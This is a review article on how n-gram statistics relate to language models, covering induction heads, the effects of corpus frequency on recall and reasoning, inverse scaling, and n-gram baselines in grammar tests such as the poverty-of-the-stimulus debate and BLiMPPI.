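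The researchers also built n-gram heads into language models with 340 million parameters, replacing two ordinary layers with n-gram layers of the same size. These heads attend equally to every position that follows an earlier exact match of the latest one, two or three tokens. After training on 7 billion tokens of ordinary text, the change lowered a transformer's perplexity from 16.96 to 15.82. Perplexity fell by 4.2% for RetNet and 2.6% for GLA, the other two architectures tested. With heads that matched only one token, GLA improved by 0.7%, so the longer matches contributed to its gain.

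Transformers can learn such heads themselves, so the 6.7% gain suggests that this model hadn't learned to match contexts very well. But 7 billion tokens is a short training run, and the gain may shrink in larger models trained for longer.

### A baseline that counts in both places

*Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2024) adds a hand-built induction head to the ∞-gram. In the paper's example, a prompt about machine-learning conferences ends with "international conference on". In the corpus, the next word is "information" in 18 of 30 cases and "learning" in 10. Earlier in the prompt, it was "learning" once and "deep" once.

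Their model, Induction-Gram, looks for the longest match in both the prompt and the corpus. If the longer match exceeds a threshold of eight or nine tokens, the model uses the counts from that match, preferring the prompt in a tie. Otherwise it uses fuzzy matching, in which every earlier passage in the prompt adds a fraction of a count for the token that followed it. The fraction depends on how similar the passage is to the current one.

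The table shows how often each predictor's top choice was the actual next token, given up to 1,024 tokens of context. The corpus was OpenWebText, with 9 billion tokens. BabyLM is a small collection for training models on limited data, and FineWeb consists of web pages.

| Predictor | BabyLM | Pile | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞-gram, corpus only | 16.7% | 22.7% | 25.5% |
| Exact matching, prompt only | 36.7% | 37.0% | 17.2% |
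| Fuzzy matching, prompt only | 41.1% | 38.7% | 25.2% |
| Induction-Gram | 41.8% | 42.7% | 27.2% |
| GPT-2 | 46.9% | 52.3% | 39.0% |

On two of the three datasets, exact matches in a prompt of about a thousand tokens predicted the next token far better than matches in a corpus of 9 billion tokens. Much of this advantage comes from the corpus being unlike the test text. When Kim and colleagues used 383 billion tokens from the Pile's own training set, with a different tokeniser, the ∞-gram alone reached 49.2% accuracy on the Pile, and Induction-Gram, which adds the induction head, reached 50.3%. With the same corpus, adding the induction head raised accuracy from 33.5% to 49.4% on BabyLM but lowered it from 39.3% to 38.0% on FineWeb. Llama-2 7B, a neural model with the same tokeniser, scored between 57% and 64% on all three datasets.

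Induction-Gram is therefore a much stronger baseline than corpus counts where the prompt and corpus differ, but it is less suitable as a control. It scores the similarity of passages with a neural network of three or four transformer layers, which learned to do this from a large language model. A user can see which earlier passages contributed to a prediction, but not why the network rated them as similar. The baseline may therefore contain some of what it is supposed to control for. Exact matching in the prompt avoids this problem, and combining exact matches from the prompt and the corpus would make a cleaner control, but Kim and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include such a combination.

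### What remains without copying

Catherine Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads might underlie most in-context learning, partly because these heads appear in training just as models start to benefit much more from long contexts. But an induction head can't copy an answer that isn't in the prompt, and some tasks require one, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo". A skip-trigram learned from the corpus might link "Egypt" to "Cairo", but others would link it to "Nile" or "pyramids", so the model has to infer from the examples which relation to use.

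Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task demonstrated by the prompt's examples. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts for a task, then ran the model on prompts with scrambled answers and replaced the head's output with that average. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head carried information about the task.

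The researchers then disabled heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters by replacing each head's output with an average. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. Disabling induction heads also reduced accuracy somewhat, but the two groups overlap slightly, so the researchers also tested disabling induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little harm as disabling random heads. In the smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally.

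Earlier researchers had instead mostly measured how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with at least 345 million parameters, that measure depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though the difference was smaller in larger models. Many function-vector heads also started out as induction heads during training, so copying might still be a necessary step towards the more abstract skill.

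Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a billion-parameter model with a loss that rewarded copying less. Their method, Hapax, leaves a token out of the loss if it completes a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the context, which excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model correctly continued a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the Hapax model. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect.

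Performance fell much less on tasks like the one about capitals. By the end of training, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% on 34 such tasks and the Hapax model 19.5%. In some of these tasks, the correct answer could also appear in one of the examples, which makes copying useful. When the researchers removed such examples, the ordinary model fell to 15.1% and the Hapax model rose to 22.1%. On three sentence-level tasks, removing them cut the ordinary model's score from 39.2% to 4.7%, so nearly all its apparent success there depended on having the answer in the prompt.

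The Hapax model's lead doesn't necessarily mean that it learns tasks better. Where the current token has occurred before, Hapax counts the loss only if something new follows, which trains the model not to copy. Of the ten heads best at finding earlier matches, six lowered the probability of the matching token, compared with two in the ordinary model. Lowering it would help on any test where the answers in the examples are always wrong for the question. It is safer to conclude that abstract in-context learning can develop with much less copying. Function-vector heads still developed, which counts against strong induction heads being a necessary step, but some weaker matching remained. Accuracy was also low overall, and the largest model tested had 2.8 billion parameters.

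Şahin and colleagues also found that the sudden gain from long contexts disappears when they measured it only on tokens that copying can't predict. The ordinary model still benefits from a longer context on those tokens, but the benefit develops gradually.

Some of the remaining in-context learning may use a more abstract form of induction. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue a pattern among abstract variables instead of particular tokens. For example, the third word in each group might repeat the first, whatever the words are. These heads occur in similar places to function-vector heads and attend to similar things, and their output can serve as a function vector. A table of token sequences from the prompt would not capture such a pattern when the words were new, but a rule about positions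 could still describe it.

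## Do corpus counts predict which questions a model gets right?

Language models recall frequently mentioned facts more accurately than rare ones, and this was still true in 2025 and 2026 tests of models with public training data. Most of the corpus counts that predict accuracy are not n-gram counts. The correlation doesn't prove that repetition helped, since common facts may be easier or explained better.

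### Counting facts instead of phrases

Looser counts record how often a single term occurs, or how often two terms occur near each other or in the same document, without requiring an exact run of tokens as n-gram counts do.

Looser counts suit facts because a text can state the same fact in many ways. Dante's birthplace might appear as "Dante was born in Florence" or "Florence, the poet's native city", or the two names might be in different sentences. These wordings share few n-grams. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) therefore counted the documents that mention both a question's main subject and its answer, using software that recognises different names for the same person or place.

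The method also counts documents that mention both names but don't answer the question. In a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Even so, counting documents that mention both names predicted accuracy better than counting each name separately. When fewer than five documents mentioned both names, neither name's own count correlated with accuracy.

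BLOOM-176B, a model from 2022, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both names, and over 55% when about 10,000 did. Document counts from five corpora ranked the questions similarly, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A public corpus can therefore stand in for undisclosed training data, though imperfectly. Because the substitute is imperfect, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a study of 32 models, treats its findings about frequency as associations.

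Counts of short n-grams seem to be much weaker predictors. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) counted 2- and 3-grams ending in the correct answer in a 25.7-billion-token sample of OLMo-7B's training data. It then tried to predict how the model's preference for the correct answer changed between 83 billion and 2.5 trillion tokens of training. Answer frequency was the strongest predictor, but it explained only about 2% of the variance left unexplained by the other predictors. This result isn't directly comparable with Kandpal and colleagues', because it concerns changes during training instead of final accuracy. Nguyen likewise found that stability across training runs was a better predictor than raw frequency of where n-gram rules fit a transformer.

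### Arithmetic with common and rare numbers

A model has to learn facts one at a time, but a method for multiplying works for any number. If a model has learned such a method, how often the numbers appear in its training data shouldn't much affect its accuracy.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J, which was trained on the Pile. Each problem combined a number below 100 with a number from 1 to 50, as in "What is 23 times 18?", and the prompts included two solved examples. They ranked cases by how often the first number occurs in the Pile, and separately by how often it occurs within five words of the answer. For each ranking, they compared accuracy on the most frequent and least frequent tenths of cases.

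| Task | Overall accuracy | Gap by frequency of the first number | Gap by frequency of the first number near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 89.9 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.9 points |

Some of the gap in multiplication is probably due to difficulty. The most common numbers are likely to include 1, 2 and 10, which are also the easiest to multiply by. Neighbouring numbers make a fairer comparison, and accuracy still differed by more than 20 points between 23 and 24.

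The gap nearly disappeared when GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end of the number. With eight examples in the prompt, the model was almost always right. Frequency may therefore matter less once a model has learned a rule that works for every case.

### When the correct answer is an unlikely string

A question can also be hard because its answer is unusual text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that training on next-word prediction would make models worse at producing improbable answers than probable ones, even in tasks with only one correct answer.

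Their argument uses Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

In a cipher, only one message fits the coded text, so how common that message is should be irrelevant. But suppose a model decodes imperfectly, so that the coded text fits the correct word "cot" only four times as well as it fits "cat". If "cat" is 20 times as common, the product of fit and frequency favours "cat" by five to one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should make the errors this calculation predicts, not that they carry it out.

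To test the prediction, they took ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some words with less likely ones, and then shuffled the result. One shuffled sentence reads "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When GPT-4 decoded a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, its accuracy was 51% for the ordinary sentences and 13% for the least probable ones. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell from 97% to 53%. A bigram model would also give the shuffled sentences a low probability, so the experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4's accuracy depends on n-gram statistics or on a fuller sense of what text is usual.

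GPT-4 was also worse at rare versions of a task than at common ones:

| Task | Version and accuracy | Version and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 1 place: 82% | Shift of 2 places: 2% |
| Form a word from a list of words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | 9/5 x + 32: 33% | 7/5 x + 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical: 80% | Reverse alphabetical: 32% |
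| Sort numbers | Ascending: 82% | Descending: 80% |

The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so examples of it are common online. For the sorting tasks, McCoy and colleagues counted mentions in C4, a large collection of web text. They found about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order, but similar numbers for ascending and descending order. GPT-4's accuracy differed greatly between alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but hardly at all between ascending and descending order. These counts measure how often people mention a task, and an n-gram table would not be able to use them to sort a list.

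The experiments used simple prompts, and McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder than others, not that models can't do them.

### Have the effects shrunk?

Training models to reason reduced the effect of task frequency on their accuracy. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks.

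Differences returned when the tasks were harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more reasoning tokens to combine second letters than to combine first letters, even though its accuracy was 99.9% on one and 100% on the other. When a model makes almost no errors, the number of reasoning tokens it uses can still show which version of a task is harder for it.

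Accuracy still rose with the probability of the answer. On the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

There is some similar evidence for GPT-5. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026), GPT-5 predicted the results of short programs less accurately, and used more tokens, when the programs were written in an unconventional form. The paper attributes this to expectations formed in training, but it compares two forms of program, not a range of corpus counts. Nobody seems to have published a direct rerun of McCoy and colleagues' tests on the strongest models of 2026, so the size of the effect in those models is unknown.

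Frequency still matters for factual recall in recent open models. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a small model whose training data is public. The researchers used a language model to check that documents containing an answer supported it, which removes many of the false matches in a simple count of shared names. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with frequent answers as on those with rare ones. When the prompt included a relevant passage, accuracy depended less on frequency, because the model could read the answer instead of recalling it.

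*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same relationship across several languages, and it appeared early in training and grew stronger later. Frequency can also affect what a trained model learns next. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued training models on documents with updated facts. The best predictor of whether a model learned the new facts about a person or place was how often the original training data mentioned that person or place. Models learned little about rare subjects and soon forgot what they learned about common ones.

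### When a familiar phrase overrides an instruction

A strong n-gram statistic can also lead a model to the wrong answer. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. In one task, Memo Trap, the prompt asks for a quotation ending in "heavy" and gives the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to choose between "heavy" and "fonder". A long n-gram match would favour "fonder" because it can't take the instruction into account.

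Most model families got steadily worse at Memo Trap as the models grew. GPT-4 scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and below every GPT-3 model. Human workers agreed with the intended answers in all the examples they checked. The task's one weakness is that a model might choose "fonder" and still reach "heavy" a few words later.

Other tasks in the contest had a similar conflict. In Resisting Correction, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including an error such as "prios" for "priors". In Redefine, the prompt defines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. Training models to follow instructions didn't reliably help, and two model families did worse on Resisting Correction after it.

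The trend doesn't always continue as models grow. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the contest's eleven tasks improved again in larger models. Adding one solved example to the prompt stopped the decline on all eleven. Without an example, though, the largest model in that study improved only slightly on Memo Trap and remained below chance.

There seems to be no published rerun of Memo Trap on current models. The below-chance score is evidence about GPT-4 in 2023, before models were trained to reason at length, and citing it as a limitation of current models would be a mistake. The o1 results suggest that reasoning would help, but that a conflict with very familiar text could still make a task harder.

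### Frequent, easy or well explained?

Frequent facts are likely to differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. They may be explained more clearly and in more contexts, and the questions about them may be simpler. Grammar tests have a similar problem when the correct sentence is also the more common wording.

Questions about rare facts might be harder for everyone, so Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. But the people could read a passage containing the answer, so the result is stronger evidence against the questions being confusing than against the facts being hard to learn.

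Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate the effect of frequency without retraining any models. They first drew a causal graph, a diagram of which variables they assumed could affect which others. They then looked for confounders, variables that influence both the supposed cause and the outcome, and compared cases with the same values of those variables. If Z stands for the confounders, the estimate is

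P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over the values z, and do(X) means setting X by intervention instead of just observing it.

One of their questions was whether a model tends to choose the answer that most often shares a sentence with the subject, whatever the prompt asks. Here X is whether an answer is the subject's most frequent partner, Y is whether the model chooses it, and Z is the number of shared sentences, grouped into ranges. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model chooses answers at these rates:

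| Shared sentences | Most frequent partner | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 30% | 20% |
| Many | 60% | 40% |

If 80% of the most frequent partners but 20% of the other answers are in the "many" row, the raw averages are 54% and 24%, a gap of 30 points. Weighting the two rows equally in both groups changes the averages to 45% and 30%, which reduces the gap to 15 points. The adjustment removes the part of the gap that comes from comparing pairs with very different counts.

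Elazar and colleagues also compared each subject's most frequent partner with its second most frequent one for the same prompt. For the web browser Safari, they compared Apple, which appears in 269 sentences with Safari, and Google, which appears in 256. They included prompts that change the relation, such as "Paris is not the capital of", to see whether a model would still answer "France".

They applied this to 32 BERT-type models, which fill in a missing word. In the smaller of the two original BERT models, being the subject's most frequent partner raised an answer's chance of being chosen by 18.5 points. Being the answer that occurred most often with the prompt's wording, whatever the subject, raised it by 12.4 points, and the presence of the exact sentence in the training data raised it by only 3. Correct knowledge alone doesn't explain the 18.5 points, because a hypothetical model that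 always gave the correct answer would have shown almost no effect from the most frequent partner. The pattern was different in a RoBERTa model trained on the same text, where the first two effects were 5.8 and 16.6 points.

These estimates are causal only if the graph includes every important confounder. The graph has no variable for how clearly a text explains a fact, so differences in clarity could still bias the results.

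### Changing the training data

Retraining a model on altered data is a more direct test. Kandpal and colleagues removed about 30% of C4, the documents relevant to a sample of trivia questions, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. It did much worse than a model trained on all of C4 on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. This shows that the documents mattered, but removing them also removed explanations and related facts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of mentions.

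In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes to the training of two OLMo 2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They found facts that a model had just learned at a given checkpoint, went back to an earlier checkpoint, and repeated that part of training with some documents replaced. Removing every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer lowered accuracy on those facts, but it was still 31 to 67 points higher than always giving the most common answer for the type of question would achieve.

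The models may have learned part of each fact earlier in training, or pieced it together from documents that mention only one of the names. When the researchers removed every document that mentioned either name, the models didn't learn the facts at all. That change affected 17 to 44% of documents, compared with at most 5% for the first change. In a separate test, the models learned the facts sooner when they were given documents with both names earlier. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in any of these experiments. Documents that mention both names therefore help a model learn a fact, but counting them leaves out much of what the model learns from.

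*How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) inserted facts into training text between 10 and 10,000 times each, using fixed sentence templates. Models remembered the facts less well beyond a certain number of repetitions, and this number was lower for larger models. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), models learned better when the training text also presented the material in other formats, such as textbooks, blog posts, and questions with answers. A raw count doesn't distinguish between a fact repeated in one template and a fact explained in several ways.

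Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, varied how often names occur in the training data and tracked the effect during training. Their models answered questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Larger countries get more mentions, so choosing the more frequently mentioned country often works, but here it wrongly gives France. At each checkpoint, the researchers tested how well the names' frequencies up to that point in training, their order in the question, and the true values each predicted the model's choice.

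In models with 163 million parameters, the best predictor was frequency at first, then order. The true values became the best predictor only if the training text included enough worked comparisons. Models trained on text selected to mention each country about equally often relied much less on frequency early on and learned the correct comparison sooner. Models trained on text with the usual uneven frequencies still had some bias towards common names at the end of training.

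The same order appeared in OLMo-2 32B, which was trained on ordinary text. At its first public checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor for 15 of 18 kinds of comparison. These included eight of the nine that ask for the smaller value, where the more common name is usually wrong. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models later learned to compare countries by area, but the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions never did. Chan and colleagues didn't alter the training data for OLMo-2, so only their small models provide causal evidence. Even for those models, choosing text that mentioned the countries equally often also changed its topics, such as by replacing some articles on American politics with articles about less prominent places.

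## When can an n-gram model pass a test of grammar?

An n-gram model can pass a test of grammar if the correct sentences contain common word sequences that the incorrect ones lack. A bigram model trained on speech to babies chose the correct form of a complex English question 96% of the time. When other researchers repeated the experiment, they traced most of the model's success to two common pairs, "who is" and "that is". With that cue removed, the model chose correctly only 18% of the time and made no choice in nearly half the cases.

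### Colourless green ideas

The argument over statistics and grammar goes back to *Syntactic Structures* (1957), in which the linguist Noam Chomsky compared two strings of words:

- Colourless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colourless.

Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. Any statistical model would then treat both as equally remote from English, yet speakers recognise the first as grammatical though meaningless and the second as ungrammatical. Sprouse et al. note in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* that people read the second aloud in a flat voice, like a list, and have trouble remembering it.

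Pereira (2000) replied in *Formal grammar and information theory* that this argument works only if the model gives zero probability to everything absent from its training data. Smoothed models don't, and one of the first smoothing methods had appeared in 1953.

Smoothing alone isn't enough, though. If none of the word pairs has occurred, simple interpolation falls back on the frequency of each word. Both strings contain the same five words, so they get the same probability. Pereira instead used a bigram model with hidden classes of words,

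P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(y | c)

where the sum runs over the classes c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the words that follow "green" belong to a class of nouns, and that "ideas" makes up 0.2% of that class. Then "ideas" has a probability of 0.001 after "green", even if nobody has ever written "green ideas". If only 1% of the words that follow "ideas" belong to a class of adjectives, and "green" makes up 0.2% of it, the probability of "green" after "ideas" is 0.00002, which is 50 times lower.

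Pereira's model had 16 classes, which it learned from newspaper text. It gave the first string about 200,000 times the probability of the second. An advantage of about 21 to 1 at each of the four word pairs would produce that ratio. For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, such a model has about 1.6 million probabilities to estimate, compared with 2.5 billion in a full bigram table.

This refutes Chomsky's claim about *any* statistical model, though the claim still holds for a plain table of counts if the word pairs are absent. The example was also a poor one, since Sprouse et al. report that the trigrams of the reversed string are jointly about 38 times less probable than those of the original.

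But a single pair can't show that probability tracks grammaticality in general, and this pair is easy because the reversed string goes wrong at nearly every word. Sprouse et al. conclude that anyone who proposes current probabilistic models as alternatives to theories of syntax must either modify the models or accept that they fail on some phenomena.

### The dispute over English questions

Chomsky later used English questions to argue that children are born with some knowledge of grammar. To turn "The man is happy" into a question, one moves "is" to the front. "The man who is hungry is ordering dinner" contains two candidates, and only the second can move:

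- Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?
- Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner? (incorrect)

A child who had learned from short sentences to move the first "is" would produce the incorrect form. Children rarely if ever make this mistake, although they hear very few questions of this kind. Chomsky concluded that children's experience doesn't contain enough information for them to learn the right rule from it. This is a well-known example of the "poverty of the stimulus" argument.

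Reali and Christiansen (2005), in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, looked for indirect evidence in the speech that children hear. They trained a bigram model on about 10,700 utterances by adults to children aged 13 to 21 months. The corpus included no questions of the relevant kind. They then made 100 pairs of questions like the two above, and the correct version had the lower cross-entropy in 96 of them.

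In an earlier version of the study, *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument*, the bigram model scored 95% and a trigram model 92%. Both used interpolation, with equal weight on the longer and shorter contexts. Reali and Christiansen also cited evidence that eight-month-old babies notice which syllables tend to follow each other, so children might be able to use such statistics, though they didn't claim to have shown that children do.

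Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (*Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, 2008) repeated the experiment with a slightly different selection from the same recordings and got 87%. They then worked out which bigrams were responsible. Only three bigrams in each version of a question differ from those in the other. The table shows these for "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and the incorrect "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" The numbers are smoothed probabilities on a common scale, so only their ratios matter.

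| Version | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | who is: 134.84 | is crying: 0.04 | crying hurt: 0.03 |
| Incorrect | who crying: 0.04 | crying is: 7.18 | is hurt: 0.03 |

"Is crying" never occurs in the corpus. The adults said "she's crying", and the model treats "she's" as one word. "Who crying" doesn't occur either, so both pairs get a score that depends only on the frequency of "crying", and they cancel out. "Crying hurt" and "is hurt" cancel out in the same way. That leaves "who is" and "crying is". Only "who is" occurs in the corpus, which makes the correct question about 19 times as probable as the incorrect one.

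Every correct question in the test contained "who is" or "that is" at this point, and Kam and colleagues attribute 80 of the 87 successes to these two pairs. In the corpus, "who is" always came from questions such as "Who is in there?" and "that is" from statements such as "That is a rose." Neither came from a relative clause, a clause that describes a noun, like "who is crying". The model succeeded because English happens to use the same words for different purposes, which is unrelated to the grammar being tested.

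### Removing the cue

To confirm this, Kam and colleagues ran five more tests. In two of them, they edited the corpus and the questions. They first labeled "who" and "that" differently when these words introduced a relative clause, as if English, like Finnish, had a relative pronoun that looks like no other word. They then replaced these relative pronouns with "the", since some languages use the same word for "the" and the relative pronoun.

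Two other tests used ordinary English questions that don't contain the cue, such as "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" and "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" The last test used a corpus of 21,557 utterances in Dutch, which forms questions by moving the main verb.

| Test | Correct | Incorrect | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type of question | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Relative pronouns labelled separately | 18% | 36% | 46% |
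| Relative pronouns replaced with "the" | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| Dutch questions | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

Some of the low scores are due to ties. Splitting the ties evenly raises the 18% for separately labelled pronouns to 41%, which is still below chance. For questions like the one about the wagon, the model was right more than twice as often as it was wrong, so a weak cue may have remained. But none of the other scores comes near the original 87%.

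Kam and colleagues don't claim to prove that children need innate grammar, because a better statistical learner might succeed where bigrams fail. Reali and Christiansen had also tested a neural network, but only on the type of question that bigrams could already answer. Kam's later work with larger corpora, including speech to older children, improved results only modestly, so more data doesn't seem to be the solution.

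In *Statistical Learning of Complex Questions*, Fitz tested a learner that recorded how often one word came before another anywhere in a sentence, as well as how often the two were adjacent. The learner trained on 20,000 sentences from an artificial language resembling English. These sentences included simple questions and relative clauses, but no questions with relative clauses. The learner then had to put the words of a question with a relative clause in order.

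On questions like "Is a cat that a boy is chasing jumping?", the bigram and trigram models never put the words in a correct order, while Fitz's learner did so 71% of the time. It never moved the wrong "is". So even though bigrams fail on these questions, a learner that uses simple counts of word order isn't ruled out. But Fitz's learner had an easier task than a child in one respect, because it received exactly the words it needed.

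### Minimal pairs

Researchers now use the same kind of comparison to test neural language models. A minimal pair is a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one that differ in one small respect. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. BLiMP (2020), a well-known collection of English minimal pairs, covers 12 grammatical phenomena.

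A short context is enough for some pairs. A bigram model can choose "The keys are here" over "The keys is here", just as it chooses "There are" over "Their are". It fails if another noun comes between the subject and the verb:

- The keys to the cabinet are here.
- The keys to the cabinet is here. (incorrect)

In "the keys to the cabinet are", a bigram or trigram model predicts the verb without using "keys", and "cabinet is" is probably more common than "cabinet are". A 5-gram model's context includes "keys to the cabinet", but this only helps if that sequence occurs in its corpus followed by a verb. Otherwise the model backs off to a shorter context without "keys" and has the same problem. Adding a word, as in "the keys to the old cabinet", puts "keys" outside the 5-gram model's context.

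Many benchmarks use sentences generated from templates. The same cue can then appear in every item, which can lead to the problem that Kam and colleagues found. In 2023, Héctor Vázquez Martínez and colleagues argued that simple baselines can rival neural models on some such benchmarks.

### Polarity items in 33 languages

*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested n-gram and neural models on 12,866 minimal pairs in 33 languages. The pairs concern negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" and "ever" that usually need a negation, a question or a similar context. In standard English, "She does not drink milk anymore" is grammatical, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not. The researchers made most pairs by editing natural sentences, for instance by deleting a negation or changing "few of them" to "some of them".

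A 5-gram model was trained for each language on about a gigabyte of text, adjusted for how many bytes the language needs to express the same content. These models averaged 63.2%, while the 12 multilingual neural models averaged 92.0%. The best neural model, Gemma-3 27B, scored 97.9%. On the English pairs, the 5-gram model scored 62.3% and every multilingual model scored over 98%.

Scores varied widely between languages around the average of 63.2%, and some of the differences have more to do with how the pairs were made than with grammar. The 5-gram models scored about 89% on Finnish and Lithuanian. In those languages, the researchers kept the negation and replaced the polarity item with an ordinary word such as "someone", which apparently produced word sequences that never occur. The models scored only 41% on Turkish and 34% on Persian. Both languages express negation inside the verb, so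 a model that treats each word as a unit can't recognise the negation separately.

Deleting a negation also makes the incorrect sentence shorter, which can raise its probability regardless of grammar. In the seven languages with both deletion and replacement pairs, the 5-gram models scored 60.0% when the edit deleted a word and 71.6% when it replaced one. A model can therefore score below 50% even when it is working normally.

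Güven and colleagues then divided the pairs according to whether the 5-gram model got them right. This split predicted the neural models' errors better than any other factor they tested. The table includes two sizes of Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language.

| Neural model | Accuracy where the 5-gram model is right | Accuracy where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 100 MB of text | 93.5% | 73.6% |
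| Goldfish, 1 GB of text | 98.5% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 92.5% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Average of 12 multilingual models | 94.5% | 87.7% |

The right-hand column is more informative because if neural models passed these tests only by using the same local counts as the 5-gram models, they should fail where the 5-gram models fail. The larger Goldfish models are the fairest comparison, since they were trained on a similar amount of text from the same collection. They chose correctly in 87.8% of the pairs that the 5-gram models got wrong. Gemma was trained on far more text, so some of its advantage could come from word sequences that don't appear in a gigabyte of text.

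The gap between the columns doesn't show that neural models rely on 5-gram counts either. Both kinds of model did worse as the distance between the polarity item and the word that permits it increased, so long distances could explain some of their shared errors. Defective pairs are probably also more common among those the 5-gram model gets wrong than among those it gets right. When speakers of 17 of the languages checked samples, they judged that about 10% of the pairs didn't show the intended contrast, with 30% in English.

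The researchers corrected or removed the faulty pairs they found. In one type, their program had removed a negative context by changing "without saying anything" to "with saying anything". The result is ungrammatical, but "with saying" is already wrong before the polarity item "anything" appears. A bigram model could use this local cue to choose the correct sentence without any information about polarity.

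The same study has some bearing on the poverty of the stimulus. Models trained with ten passes over only about 20 million words, far less text than large language models use, performed well above chance on polarity items in all seven languages tested. This result shows that a general-purpose network can learn much of this pattern from limited data, but the text wasn't chosen to resemble what children hear.

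### Sentences without familiar word pairs

Another way to defeat n-gram counts is to test sentences whose word pairs never occur in the training data, as Chomsky intended with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." Reali, Dale and Christiansen (2005) tried this on people in *Colorless Green Ideas Sleep Furiously Revisited*. They assigned 12 consonants to four classes, which stood for adjectives, nouns, verbs and adverbs. A grammatical sequence had one letter from each class, in that order. Forty-nine students saw 60 such sequences and then judged whether new ones were similar.

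The students accepted 72% of the grammatical sequences that contained one new pair of letters, 65% of those with two and 59% of those in which all three pairs were new. They accepted about 28% of the ungrammatical ones. Memory for adjacent pairs can't explain the difference, but memory for position could. Every grammatical sequence had four letters, and each letter always appeared in the same place, so a student could do well by remembering that C comes first and H comes last.

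A second experiment mostly avoids this problem, because its sentences had two to five words and nouns could come first, second or third. The researchers trained a simple recurrent network, an early type of neural network that reads one word at a time, to predict the next word. They tested it on a grammatical sentence made entirely of new word pairs. The network's average error was 0.75, about the same as on the training sentences. The error rose to 0.82 when two words were swapped and 0.95 when the sentence was reversed.

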